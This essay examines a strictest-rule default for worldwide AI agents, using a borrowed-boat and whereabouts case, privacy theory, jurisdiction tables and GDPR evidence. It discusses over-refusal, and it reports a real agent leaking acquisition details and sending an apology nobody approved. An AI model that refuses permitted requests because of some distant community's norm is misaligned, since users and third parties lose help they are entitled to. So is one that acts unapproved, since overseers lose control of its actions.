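# Applying the strictest ownership or privacy rule everywhere as a default for global AI agents

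## What the strictest-rule default asks of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for instance by sending messages, moving files, buying or lending, as well as answering questions. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) write that these systems also pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. A company that sells one agent worldwide has customers who disagree about property and personal information. Ownership norms are shared expectations about who owns a thing and who may use, take, lend or ask for it, while privacy norms are shared expectations about who may pass which information to whom, and on what conditions. Some of these norms are law, and many are only custom.

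A company has to decide what its agent does when nobody has told the agent whose norms to follow. One simple policy, the strictest-rule default, is to find the most restrictive norm in any place where the agent operates and follow it everywhere. Some companies reportedly did something similar with European data protection law, an example of the "Brussels effect", in which EU rules spread abroad partly because firms find it cheaper to follow one strict standard than many different ones.

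### The boat and the cousin

A woman who keeps a small motorboat at a mooring near her parents' village is away for the week. Her home agent runs her calendar, answers her messages and can send people the code to the box that holds the boat key. On Wednesday her cousin asks the agent if he can borrow the boat on Saturday and where she is. She left no instructions about either request, and she isn't answering her phone.

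Under an owner's-consent norm, nobody may take the boat until the owner says yes, and her silence counts as a no. The agent therefore withholds the code and offers to pass on the cousin's request. Under a norm of sharing with kin, the cousin has a claim on a boat that would otherwise sit idle, and a relative who refuses him without a reason wrongs him. In that case, the agent sends him the code and perhaps asks when he will be back.

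The answer to the question about her whereabouts also depends on the norm. Under a strict privacy norm, the agent may not tell anyone where she is, even a relative, unless she agrees, so it declines to answer. Under a relaxed norm, relatives know where the others are, so the agent tells him she is in Lisbon until Sunday. A refusal would probably worry him.

The agent's answer to one request can also reveal the answer to the other. If it says it can't lend the boat because the owner is abroad, it has partly answered the other question. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, warns of leaks like this one. Its example is a pet-care assistant whose delivery schedule lets someone infer that the home is empty. So a strict privacy norm also limits the reasons the agent can give for refusing to lend the boat.

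The agent should often wait and ask her. But Jenkins and colleagues expect that asking for explicit consent at every decision would fail, because cookie banners have already taught people to click without thinking. They regard the right threshold for asking as an open question. And if the agent is still waiting for her answer when Saturday comes, it has in effect refused the cousin.

### The policy, step by step

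A norm set is the whole body of ownership or privacy norms of one community or jurisdiction. With that term, the strictest-rule default comes to this:

1. Collect the norm sets of every community and jurisdiction where the agent operates, whether or not anyone in the present case belongs to them.
2. For the request at hand, find the norm that restricts the agent most.
3. Stay within that norm, unless someone with the authority to do so has told the agent otherwise.

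Suppose each of the four norms in the boat case has supporters among the agent's customers. Then step 2 picks owner's consent for the boat and strict privacy for the whereabouts, so the cousin gets neither the boat nor the whereabouts, even if everyone in the village, including him and the woman, would have handed over the key and mentioned Lisbon.

Under Step 1, each new country the company sells in adds at least one norm set, so the agent's answers can stay the same or become stricter, but not looser. The cousin could lose his Saturday because of a product launch on another continent, although nothing in his village has changed. Step 2 runs separately for each request, so the answer about the boat may come from one community and the answer about Lisbon from another. People who guard their property closely may talk freely about their travels, so the agent's combined behaviour might not match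 the customs of any community.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses "defaults" for lower-level rules that users or developers can override, and separates these from root-level rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the whole ordering the Chain of Command, which is used to decide which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, developers and users conflict. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for a similar trio: Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users.

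If users can change the strictest rule, the woman can switch it off just by telling the agent that family may take the boat. If the developer sets the rule at the root level, she can't, and it is no longer a default but a constraint that principals cannot override. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss such constraints as one answer to badly behaved principals.

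The cousin is not the agent's principal. He may well be right that boats have always been passed around in their family, but the agent should treat his message as evidence about the family, not as an instruction it must follow. The woman's authority is also limited. She can release her boat and disclose her own whereabouts, but if she is in Lisbon because her sister is in hospital there, it is less clear that she can disclose her sister's illness. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) argues more generally that the other people a user writes about also become subjects of the information.

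What it means to "follow" a rule also needs care, because many communities profess a rule but practice a softer one. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem in data protection, where comprehensive automated monitoring could lead to strict enforcement of rules that are rarely enforced now, even if legislators never intended such aggressive use. An agent that applies "always ask the owner" literally, every time and for every cousin, may be stricter than anyone in the community the rule came from.

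### Following the user, the owner or the place

The policy has three obvious alternatives. The agent could follow the norms of its user, the norms of the thing's owner (or the information's subject), or the norms of the place.

In the boat case the woman is both user and owner, so the user's norms and the owner's norms are the same. They would differ if the agent belonged to the cousin instead. Suppose it still has the key code from last summer, and he tells it to get the boat ready. He grew up with sharing and still lives by it, but she moved to the city years ago and now expects people to ask. The agent would open the box if it followed his norms, but would write to her first if it followed hers. What the norms of the place require depends on the village. Under the strictest-rule default, the agent would leave the box shut regardless of what the cousin, the woman or the village thinks.

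Agency law, the law of acting on another's behalf, favours the user. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that picks a vendor for its stated commitment to ending animal cruelty, a value the agent acquired in training. The developer's idea of harmlessness then interferes with the loyalty the agent owes the user. The paper proposes training agents to be loyal except where the act would break the law. By that standard, the strictest-rule default looks bad in the original case, where the woman's agent may be turning away her relatives for the sake of strangers' customs. Loyalty is a much poorer guide when the boat belongs to someone other than the user.

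Following the rules of the place is harder than it sounds, because someone has to decide which place counts. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list the candidates for law: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. They leave open who chooses among these, and suggest that systems could draw on geolocation data and on legal databases for each jurisdiction. Carter, in *Your AI Doesn't Know Where It Is*, a slide deck on the website of New Zealand's privacy regulator, argues that what matters is where the data subjects "wake up in the morning", not where the servers or head offices are. Applied to the cousin's question, this test is circular, because the agent needs the woman's location to find out which privacy norms protect it. Custom is also harder to map than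 law, since two families on the same quay can hold different norms about boats.

The strictest-rule default needs none of these facts about the people involved. That is a large part of its appeal.

### Acting on people who never signed up

The woman accepted the agent's terms of service, but the cousin and the sister in hospital did not. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern when an agent's actions affect bystanders who have never dealt with it, and they leave the question unanswered. The agent may have only a text message and a calendar to go on. A neighbour looking after the house and facing the same two requests would know the cousin, whether he brought the boat back last time, and perhaps that the family is informal about such things.

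Some of its mistakes are also hard to undo. The boat will probably be back on Saturday night, but the cousin will still know about Lisbon. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. Gardhouse and colleagues recount a real case from 2025 in which a start-up's agent told an outside party confidential details of a possible acquisition, then sent an apology that nobody had approved.

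### What "lend me the boat" asks for

Lawyers and philosophers often treat ownership as a bundle of separable rights, an analysis that owes much to the jurists W. N. Hohfeld and Tony Honoré. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) breaks the usual title to a physical thing into four parts:

- the liberty to use it;
- the right to exclude others from it;
- the power to license others, which covers lending;
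- the power to transfer it for good.

The cousin wants a licence to use the boat for one day, not ownership of it. A norm of sharing with kin limits only the woman's right to exclude relatives. It needn't affect her liberty to use the boat or her power to sell it. The encyclopedia has a legal parallel in the "right to roam", by which some jurisdictions limit a landowner's exclusive possession.

The agent therefore has to apply Step 2 of the default separately to each right in the bundle. A community might let any cousin borrow a family's boat but forbid anyone to sell it outside the family. That community is looser about borrowing and stricter about selling than a city where owners lend and sell as they please, so which of the two has the stricter ownership norm depends on the right being compared.

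Some theorists reject the bundle view and hold that ownership is a single relation between a person and a thing. Even many defenders of the bundle treat the right to exclude as the key to it. Others, such as Larissa Katz and Hanoch Dagan, put more weight on the owner's power to set the agenda for the thing. An agent can safely keep the cousin off the boat if exclusion is what matters most in ownership. But if setting the agenda matters most, refusing a loan the woman would gladly have made overrides her, much as lending against her wishes would.

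### What "where is she?" asks for

The most useful tool for the second request is contextual integrity, the theory that privacy means information flows as the norms of its context require. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set it out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) restates that a privacy norm has five parameters and that a description is ambiguous if it leaves one out.

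| Parameter | In the cousin's question | A change that could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman's agent | A friend who met her at the airport |
| Recipient | Her cousin | A data broker |
| Subject | The woman | The woman and her sister |
| Information type | Where she is this week | Her live position on a map |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | Her consent, or kinship alone | Only in an emergency |

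Even the first row is debatable. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice assistants with older adults, describes a debate among its researchers about where such a device belongs in the scheme. Some evidence supports the recipient row. A study covered by the trade outlet CPO Magazine found that relatives are among the parties people trust most with location data, and data brokers among those they trust least. On information type, *What Is It About Location?* (Martin and Nissenbaum, 2020) argues that companies exploit the ambiguity of "location" to get around strict rules. A rule against disclosing location has to specify whether "she's out of town" counts.

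In the boat case, the strict and relaxed norms share four of five parameters and differ only in the transmission principle. The strict norm requires the woman's consent, while the relaxed norm requires only that he is family. Nissenbaum treats consent as one transmission principle among many, alongside confidence, reciprocity and legal requirement. She also rejects a presumption in favour of stopping a flow of information, so under her theory keeping quiet is not in itself a point in the agent's favour.

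She does allow designers to fix a parameter in advance where the setting is closed. An app for friends, for example, might reasonably rely on the subject's consent throughout. The strictest-rule default makes the same kind of simplification in an open setting, where an agent deals with doctors, shops and cousins in one afternoon.

Working through the parameters each time is also difficult, because someone still has to supply the norms. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes a prompt that has an agent consider, before it sends anything, who will read the message, which norms apply to that reader and which details fit those norms. One of its examples is a family group thread, described as "informal but not a place for medical or financial detail". Many families would agree, but in others a cousin would be hurt to be the last to hear that a relative was in the hospital.

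### Three objections

The plainest objection to the strictest-rule default is that it causes over-refusal. If his family's norm is the right one to apply, the cousin's request was acceptable and should not have been refused, and a policy that consults every norm set in the world will often make this mistake. Another objection is that it makes the woman and her cousin live by the customs of people they have never met, who have no stake in the boat. The last is that "strictest" may have no meaning. Lending the boat without the woman's permission violates the owner's-consent norm, but keeping it from her cousin violates the norm of sharing with kin. Neither norm is a stricter version of the other, so step 2 has no strictest rule to pick.

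## Why a cautious designer would choose it

A designer can accept that the strictest-rule default will refuse the cousin too often and still prefer it, usually because some mistakes are much worse than others. If the agent wrongly withholds the user's trip to Lisbon, her cousin is annoyed for a few days. Wrongly telling him is worse because the news may reach a burglar, and she can't take it back.

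### How sure the agent has to be

Let p be the chance that telling the cousin is wrongful, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it isn't. Telling him has an expected loss of pL. Keeping quiet has an expected loss of (1 − p)B, the benefit that he and the woman would miss. So withholding is better when

pL > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(B + L).

If a wrongful disclosure would do 49 times as much harm as a proper one would do good (L = 49, B = 1), the threshold is 1/50, or 2%, so the agent should keep quiet unless it is at least 98% sure that telling him is all right. If the stakes are even (L = 1, B = 1), the threshold is 50%, and the agent should do whatever is more likely to be right. Lending the boat is probably closer to even stakes, since he will bring it back on Saturday night and a boatyard can fix a scratched hull. The same formula can therefore make an agent very cautious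 about revealing her whereabouts but fairly relaxed about lending her boat.

When the threshold is low, the agent needs a precise estimate of p. An agent that puts p at 1% when it is really 3% will give the wrong answer, and hardly anyone can judge a particular family that precisely. *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025) uses "personal privacy boundary" for the limit beyond which a particular individual would object to what is shared, and notes that a disclosure can fit general privacy norms and still cross that limit. So an agent could know the village's customs perfectly and still misjudge this woman. It can also reveal information without writing it. *SPILLage* (2026) counts clicks and scrolling among the ways web agents overshare. These problems favour caution, but not necessarily the strictest-rule default, because her own boundary may be tighter than any community's norm, in which case even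 the strictest norm would not protect her.

Computer security has a similar tradition of treating "deny access" as the safe choice, which Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* traces to a landmark paper of 1975. Part of the appeal is that people complain when a system wrongly locks them out, but a system that lets the wrong person in may go on doing so unnoticed. This works less well for the home agent, because the cousin may assume that the woman told it to say no, and so may not complain to anyone.

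Massacci argues that the principle may no longer be enough now that computers run cars and planes. Refusing can be dangerous in the boat case too. If the cousin wants to know where she is because her father has collapsed, B is very large. With B = 49 and L = 1, the threshold rises to 98%, so the agent should tell him unless it is almost certain that it shouldn't.

The formula also assumes that L and B share one scale, although the loss would fall on the woman and much of the benefit would go to her cousin. A designer who overlooks the cousin and sets B at zero gets a threshold of zero, so any doubt justifies a refusal.

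### One prohibition is enough

With the strictest-rule default, the agent doesn't need to do the calculation. If even one community forbids telling relatives where someone is, the agent withholds that information, whatever the values of p, L and B.

*Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) writes this kind of veto as a formula. A compliance agent checks what an insurer's other agents propose and allows an action only if it belongs to the set of legal actions and to the sets that satisfy environmental, social and governance rules. The designers chose those rules for the insurer, but under the strictest-rule default, the same filter would include the customs of people with no connection to the cousin or the boat.

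Suppose the company has collected 200 norm sets and exactly one forbids telling a cousin. If the agent knew nothing about the family and gave each norm set an equal chance of being the right one, p would be 0.5%, well under 2%, so the agent should tell the cousin even with L at 49. Refusing would make sense only if L were more than 199 times B.

The gap widens as the company grows. If each of 50 communities had an independent 5% chance of forbidding some act, the chance that at least one forbade it would be about 92%. Real communities borrow rules from one another, so the true figure would probably be lower.

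A defender could reply that agents are bad at weighing harm against benefit, and that letting the strictest rule veto an action is a crude substitute for that calculation. This is a fair defense when a home address or a diagnosis is at stake, because the harm is usually many times the benefit. The defense is weak for a day's use of a boat, which suggests keeping the veto for grave harms.

### Several countries' laws at once

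Sometimes the agent can't tell whose rules govern the case. Kolt and colleagues list the places whose law might apply, and these can all be in different countries. For example, the village might be in Turkey, the company in California and its servers in Ireland.

| Candidate place | In the boat case | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | Turkey, where the boat is | The woman has it book a restaurant in Lisbon |
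| Where its servers are | Ireland | The company switches data centres |
| Where its developer or deployer is | California | The company moves its head office |
| Where its user is | Portugal | She flies home on Sunday |
| Where the people affected are | Turkey and Portugal | Her sister leaves hospital and travels home |

Several of these laws can apply to one text message because one may depend on where the company is and another on where the person is. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) gives the example of the GDPR, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds organisations outside the EU when they target people there or collect their data. The Californian company could therefore have duties to the woman under the GDPR while she is in Lisbon, and still have to obey Californian law.

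Several laws can also apply at once within a single territory. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that companies providing agents in the EU must deal with the AI Act and the GDPR together, along with laws on cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability. Which laws apply depends on the agent's field, what it does to the outside world and whose rights that affects. A customer-service agent that looks up orders and pays refunds has transparency and data-protection duties. If the company uses it in certain credit or insurance decisions, it becomes a high-risk system with many more duties.

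*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that which court may hear a dispute and which country's law governs it are separate questions, so a court in one country may have to apply the law of another. A contract can sometimes settle the matter in advance. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could consult agreements that name a jurisdiction, but the cousin never signed one.

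*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested a GPT model on a much easier version of the problem. The model played a federal judge in an invented car accident case and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed the damages. The experiment specified where the court sat, where the accident happened and how sympathetic each party was. The model was far more formalist than human judges, meaning that it followed the legal rules more closely, which some people would call an improvement. It also means that a company can't assume its agent will choose the same law as a court, even between two neighbouring states with the facts already given.

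Under the strictest-rule default, the agent doesn't have to work out which law governs, because if every candidate law allows an act, the governing law does too. This is probably the best argument for the default, but it fails when the candidate laws conflict and no act satisfies them all. It also justifies following only the laws of the places in the table, while the default applies the strictest rule from anywhere, and nobody seriously thinks that Peruvian law might govern a message about a boat in Turkey. There are even fewer candidates for custom: the woman's, her cousin's and perhaps the village's.

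### Rules that add up

In *SCITUS*, a framework for organisations that use AI in Canada, Etemad (2026) argues that obeying every rule that might apply costs less there than the alternative. Etemad counts 127 distinct requirements in federal rules and those of four provinces, and finds that 23 overlap and only two potentially conflict. The rest mostly add to one another. For example, federal rules call for a scored assessment of a system's overall impact and Quebec's call for an assessment of its effect on privacy, and an organisation can do both.

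Etemad recommends "prudent compliance", which means adopting controls that satisfy every requirement that might apply. Working out the legal minimum instead is risky because courts have not settled how far federal and provincial powers over AI extend. Etemad also claims that this analysis costs more than meeting all the requirements, and that measures such as bias testing are worth having even where no law demands them.

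The claim about cost needs better evidence. Etemad, of Scitus Solutions, reports from data on 15 organisations that separate assessments for each jurisdiction take 12 to 16 weeks per system. The combined approach takes six to eight weeks in illustrative scenarios. These figures make a good case against repeating the same work, but neither measures the cost of asking a lawyer for the legal minimum.

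*SCITUS* also warns against something close to the strictest-rule default. An organisation that satisfies only the most stringent requirements may miss duties specific to one jurisdiction. For example, Quebec has a demanding rule that lets people request human review of an automated decision, but a company that offers such reviews must still write the accountability framework that Ontario's statute requires. Prudent compliance means meeting all the rules, whereas step 2 of the default looks for only the most restrictive one.

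Etemad admits that some of the conflicts are real. Testing a system for bias requires demographic data that privacy law may stop an organisation from collecting. In a scenario about sorting visa applications, 23% of people volunteer the data, which allows only a partial test. Publishing the detailed criteria would satisfy a demand for transparency but help applicants game the system. Etemad would have a governance committee weigh such trade-offs and record its reasons, but the home agent has no committee to consult before Saturday.

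The Canadian requirements mostly tell organisations to do more, such as sending a notice or keeping a record. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells developers to treat a Californian law as a baseline for the whole United States, and that law also adds a task, since it requires them to make AI-generated content detectable. An extra label or record rarely stops people from getting what they came for. Ownership and privacy norms, however, often forbid acts, so the more of them an agent obeys, the less it can do for the cousin. The Canadian organisation also bears the burden of its own caution, whereas much of the burden of the agent's caution falls on the cousin.

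Even in Canada, the rules may not stay so compatible. Etemad says they don't conflict partly because Canada has no comprehensive federal AI law, and expects that such a law could clash with provincial powers.

### Predictability and audit

Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules for Anthropic's models, but they acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate. They think rules make the most sense where errors would be severe, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

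If an agent followed family custom when asked about someone's whereabouts, a stranger could claim to be a cousin from a family that shares everything. Under the strictest-rule default, that claim wouldn't get the stranger any more information, so there would be no reason to make it. Impersonating the person being asked about might still work. The default also makes audits simpler, because an auditor can ask which rule blocked an action and look it up. An agent that weighs p, L and B is harder to audit because all three are guesses that people could dispute.

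O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has advantages over morality as a constraint on AI because it comes from a small set of authoritative sources, is usually clearer about what it requires, and has procedures for resolving disputes. The custom of sharing with kin has no official text and no appeal court. Before anyone can audit an agent against that custom, an employee has to write down what relatives in a particular community expect of each other, and may get it wrong.

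The predictability also benefits the company more than the cousin, who can't foresee an answer based on the rule of a community he has never heard of. People also don't always want predictable obedience. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic law and so won't speed in a medical emergency, even though most people would accept speeding then.

The strictest rule may also do harm in training. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model taught a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help, could come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". A model that learns to turn relatives away because of a norm on another continent might come to see itself in a similar way.

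### People whose own law is weak

The GDPR covers the woman while she is in Lisbon, but a customer in a country with no data protection law depends on what the company chooses to do. A strict worldwide default would protect both of them equally.

Development finance already has a somewhat similar rule. IFC, the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, publishes environmental, health and safety guidelines. When a host country's regulations differ from these guidelines, projects must meet whichever is stricter, so people living next to a new factory don't have to rely only on their own government's standards.

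IFC compares only two standards, and the World Bank Group wrote one of them with cost in mind. IFC's *Frequently Asked Questions EHS Guidelines* (2025) describes that standard's levels as generally achievable in new facilities at reasonable cost with existing technology, and says that existing facilities may get site-specific targets and a timetable. The strictest-rule default takes the most restrictive norm from anywhere, without checking whether it is practical.

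The argument also assumes that the stricter rule protects the weaker party. Strict limits on factory smoke usually do, but a strict ownership norm protects whoever owns the boat, and the relative who has no boat may be the one the law neglects.

Some restrictive rules are oppressive. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system clearly should not comply with laws that support slavery or racial discrimination. They find less flagrant injustice harder to handle, and they see risks in letting AI systems choose which laws to follow. Step 2 of the default makes no exception even for the clear cases. Suppose some community forbids a wife to lend property without her husband's consent. That rule is stricter than one that lets her decide, so if the woman is married, her agent would have to ask her husband about lending her own boat.

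## What companies did with European privacy law

A strict worldwide default can help people in countries with weak laws only if companies apply it to them. The GDPR was a good test because it left companies free to treat most of the world's users as before. In the spring of 2018, just before it took effect, Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies to comply with it and applied them to users everywhere. Many commentators took this as evidence of the Brussels effect. Researchers who looked beyond a few famous companies found more mixed results.

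### Five conditions and a cost comparison

Anu Bradford, the law professor who named the Brussels effect, argues that a jurisdiction can spread its rules through the market only if five conditions hold. Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues explain what each requires in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests* (2021). The last column of the table applies the conditions to a village custom about lending boats.

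| Condition | What it requires | The village custom |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Leaving the market would cost a company more than adjusting to its rules | Fails, because the village buys few agents |
| Regulatory capacity | The jurisdiction has the expertise to write rules and the authority to enforce them | Fails, because nobody in the village can fine the company |
| Stringent standards | Regulators prefer strict rules and are willing to enforce them | The custom may be strict, but has no regulator |
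| Inelastic targets | The rule attaches to something that stays put, such as consumers, so a company can't escape by moving | Holds, because the villagers stay where they are |
| Nondivisibility | Making different versions for different places is expensive | Depends on how the company builds the agent |

The strictest-rule default selects rules by stringency alone, even if nobody enforces them. Companies that follow the GDPR worldwide do so because the European market is too valuable to lose and the fines are heavy. Most customs put no such pressure on a company, so the Brussels effect can't explain why a company would adopt them everywhere. The company would need another reason, such as a fear of grave mistakes.

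Nondivisibility depends on relative costs. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical widget maker that sells in two countries. One country starts to require steel widgets, while the other still allows plastic ones, which are cheaper to make. The firm can sell steel widgets in the first country and plastic ones in the second. It will switch entirely to steel only if the added cost of running two production lines exceeds the savings from using plastic.

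Let D be the differentiation cost, which is what it costs a firm to treat people in different places by different rules. Let n be the number of customers outside the strict region, and c the extra cost of giving each of them the strict treatment. One standard is cheaper when

D > nc.

Suppose D is $1 million a year and c is 50 cents. A firm with a million customers outside the strict region would pay $500,000 to apply the strict rule to them, so it should use one standard. A firm with 100 million such customers would pay $50 million, so it should use two. If cost drives the Brussels effect, small firms should extend strict rules more often than large ones. Among firms of the same size, those with a larger share of their customers in Europe should also do so more often, because they have fewer customers elsewhere.

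### What 693 websites promised

Frankenreiter tested these predictions on the privacy policies of 693 websites. Of these, 357 were popular in the United States and belonged to companies outside the EU, and 336 served users in Germany or the UK, which was then still an EU member. The data have roughly one observation a week from late November 2017 to October 2019, a period that includes May 25, 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

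He used privacy policies because outsiders can rarely see what a company does with data. The policies are a reasonable substitute, since a company that breaks its published policy risks action by the US Federal Trade Commission. The privacy professionals he interviewed also dismissed the idea that companies quietly gave everyone the rights their policies reserved for Europeans.

Individual companies reacted differently. Amazon rewrote the policies on its European sites three days before the deadline but did not change its American one. WhatsApp explained GDPR rights at length in a new policy on its German site but kept its US policy unchanged until 2020, even though its owner, Facebook, had announced the same protections for everyone. Pinterest showed all its users the same text, which gave rights such as deletion only to users in the European Economic Area.

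Pinterest's approach makes it risky to measure the GDPR's influence by counting new words. Half of the US sites (178 of 357) added at least 10% new text between April and July 2018, compared with 20 sites over three months the previous winter. But 133 sites added nothing, and only 66 rewrote their policies as thoroughly as Google and Facebook did. The sample also included 67 services with both a US and a European policy, and 33 of them added at least five percentage points more new text to the European one.

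To find out who benefited from the new text, Frankenreiter had coders read the policies of 246 sites, 150 of them American, as they stood in April and October 2018. They checked nine items from the GDPR: seven rights, such as the right to have data erased, and two items about the company's legal grounds for collecting data. For each item, they recorded whether the site met it for everyone, only for EU citizens, or not at all. The table gives the results for October.

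| Sites | Whose protection | Average items met, out of nine | Sites meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 European sites | EU consumers | 6.13 | 73 (76%) |
| 150 US sites | EU consumers | 2.98 | 52 (35%) |
| 150 US sites | US consumers | 1.23 | 10 (7%) |

European sites had averaged only 1.57 in April, so the coding reflects the change in the law. In October, 58 of the US sites favoured EU consumers. Americans gained a little, since 44 sites improved their protection and ten reduced it.

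Some of the gains didn't last. In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their personal information. In January 2019 it changed the policy to offer full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### Large sites extended protection more often

Seventy of the US sites with hand-coded policies strengthened those policies for at least some users between April and October 2018. Frankenreiter looked at which of these sites gave Americans and Europeans the same protection. If they did so because of the cost of treating the two groups differently, they should have been mostly small sites and sites with a high share of European visitors.

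The share of European visitors had no statistically significant effect on whether a site adopted a uniform policy. Larger sites were more likely to adopt one, the opposite of what the cost theory predicts. In his model, an online shop with about 22 million monthly visits has a 24% chance of adopting a uniform policy, while one with 113 million has a 40% chance. A dating or adult site with about 22 million monthly visits has an 81% chance.

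Dating sites probably find it no harder than shops to tell Europeans from Americans, but their users care a lot about discretion. Frankenreiter therefore thinks consumer demand explains more than cost does. For the largest companies, he suggests that people may worry more about data held by powerful firms, or that the firms wanted to persuade American regulators that no new law was needed. Both explanations are conjectures, and 70 sites is a small sample for testing them.

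He also counts each site once, however many people use it. Four of the five biggest online service providers chose to comply with the GDPR worldwide, so the share of people who got the stricter rule was probably much larger than the share of companies that offered it. The evidence for the Brussels effect is therefore probably stronger when measured by users than by companies.

Frankenreiter also had no unaffected comparison group, because any website in the world could have reacted to the GDPR. The timing of the changes and their close match with the GDPR's requirements make other causes unlikely but don't rule them out. A more serious limitation is that privacy policies mainly set out rights, which a lawyer can easily restrict to Europeans. The policies may not show changes in how a company builds its website.

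### Website tracking and access requests

Christian Peukert and coauthors studied such changes by looking at websites' use of third-party services. According to Frankenreiter's summary, websites everywhere relied less on these services after the GDPR took effect, even in situations that the GDPR didn't cover. He calls this perhaps the strongest evidence for a Brussels effect driven by cost. The explanation is plausible because taking a third-party service out of a page's code removes it for every visitor, unless someone builds and maintains a second version of the page.

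But websites can also vary their code by visitor. Frankenreiter cites a study by Adrian Dabrowski and coauthors, which found that many sites handle cookies differently for visitors from the EU.

Mahieu and colleagues tested how companies respond when people ask for copies of their own data. In April and May 2018, nine people in Canada and eight in the EU sent 80 such requests to airlines and social networks. The researchers compared the responses with those in similar studies from 2013. Companies need staff and a working procedure to answer these requests, so editing a web page isn't enough. Canada was a useful comparison because its federal law had not changed and so couldn't explain any improvement there.

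Compliance improved for Canadians too, and Mahieu and colleagues think the Brussels effect is the likely cause. They attribute the improvement mainly to enforcement. The GDPR's requirements were much like those of the directive it replaced, but the possible fines were far higher. In Britain, for example, the maximum rose from £500,000 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

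The evidence is suggestive but weak. The participants included the researchers and their colleagues, and much besides the GDPR could have changed in five years. Canadians also already had a legal right to see their data, under a statute that its drafters wanted the EU to recognise as adequate. No Canadian company had ever paid a fine for breaching its duties under that statute. The companies may therefore have started to obey Canadian law without giving Canadians anything more than it required.

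### Trained dispositions and written instructions

In these studies, privacy protections spread beyond Europe more easily when they were part of how a company worked than when the company could limit them to Europeans with a single sentence. An AI agent has parts of both kinds. Its trained dispositions, such as not giving out home addresses, are in the weights of a model that all its users share. A developer who wanted different dispositions for Germany and Turkey would have to train and maintain two models, much as the widget maker would have to run two production lines. Adding a small adjustment to a shared model costs less, but someone still has to test each version.

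Instructions are much easier to vary. A company can change the text that the model reads before each conversation to suit the user's country, and it can check the user's location before letting the agent use a particular tool. Neither takes much more work than writing a clause about European users, as Pinterest did.

The GDPR precedent therefore supports sharing some dispositions more than sharing every rule. A developer could train one model to recognise that a person's whereabouts are sensitive, and use instructions to specify what relatives in a given place may know. This only works if the model follows those instructions. If training has made it refuse all questions about whereabouts, an instruction that cousins may ask might not change its behaviour.

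Custom is harder to determine, because a company can't learn from a user's location what one family expects about lending. Adapting the agent to each user therefore takes little effort for law but a lot for custom. Applying the strictest rule by default does save the company work on custom, at least until the woman tells her agent what her family does.

Agents also change who bears c. A company with a website mostly pays it itself, for example in wages for the staff who answer requests, but much of an agent's c falls on people like the cousin, who isn't a customer. A company that compares D with nc will therefore tend to set c too low and choose one strict rule too often.

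### What AI developers do now

Developers of large language models, the systems behind most AI agents, already vary their legal terms by region. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 developers in five countries, up to August 2025, for *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*. They found that developers respond to regional law in three ways. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, Anthropic has a section for residents of Brazil in its general policy, and Meta publishes separate UK terms for its AI products.

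Some regional rules are very narrow. Meta tells people not to upload images of Illinois or Texas residents to its AI products unless they have legal authority to consent. Tao and colleagues link this to those states' laws on biometric data. Under the strictest-rule default, Meta would have had to apply the restriction to images of people everywhere.

European law has still influenced the privacy policies that developers write for users everywhere. Five developers, including DeepSeek in China, identify a "data controller", which is a GDPR term, and several have replaced "personal information" with the GDPR's "personal data". Using these terms doesn't in itself give anyone a right. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added controls over the use of people's data for training, and both its general and European policies now cover opting out. Tao and colleagues see a continuing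 Brussels effect in the use of GDPR terms, but they describe the match between events and policy changes only as a correlation.

Research has found that some developers now use phrases such as "applicable laws" instead of naming particular laws. This lets one text cover many countries without constant rewriting. Each reader's rights still depend on where they live, even though the text looks like a single worldwide standard.

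Age limits come closer to a strict rule for everyone. Anthropic and AI21 Labs count everybody under 18 as a child, although the main US law on children's online privacy uses 13. xAI also used 18 but later lowered its limit to 13.

Privacy policies mostly describe what a developer does with data, so the developers' documents on model behaviour are more useful for working out how a model should answer a particular request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* instructs its models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. But it also says that what counts as private depends partly on context, so a model may give out an official's office number but not a personal one. It also asks models to respect creators' intellectual property rights.

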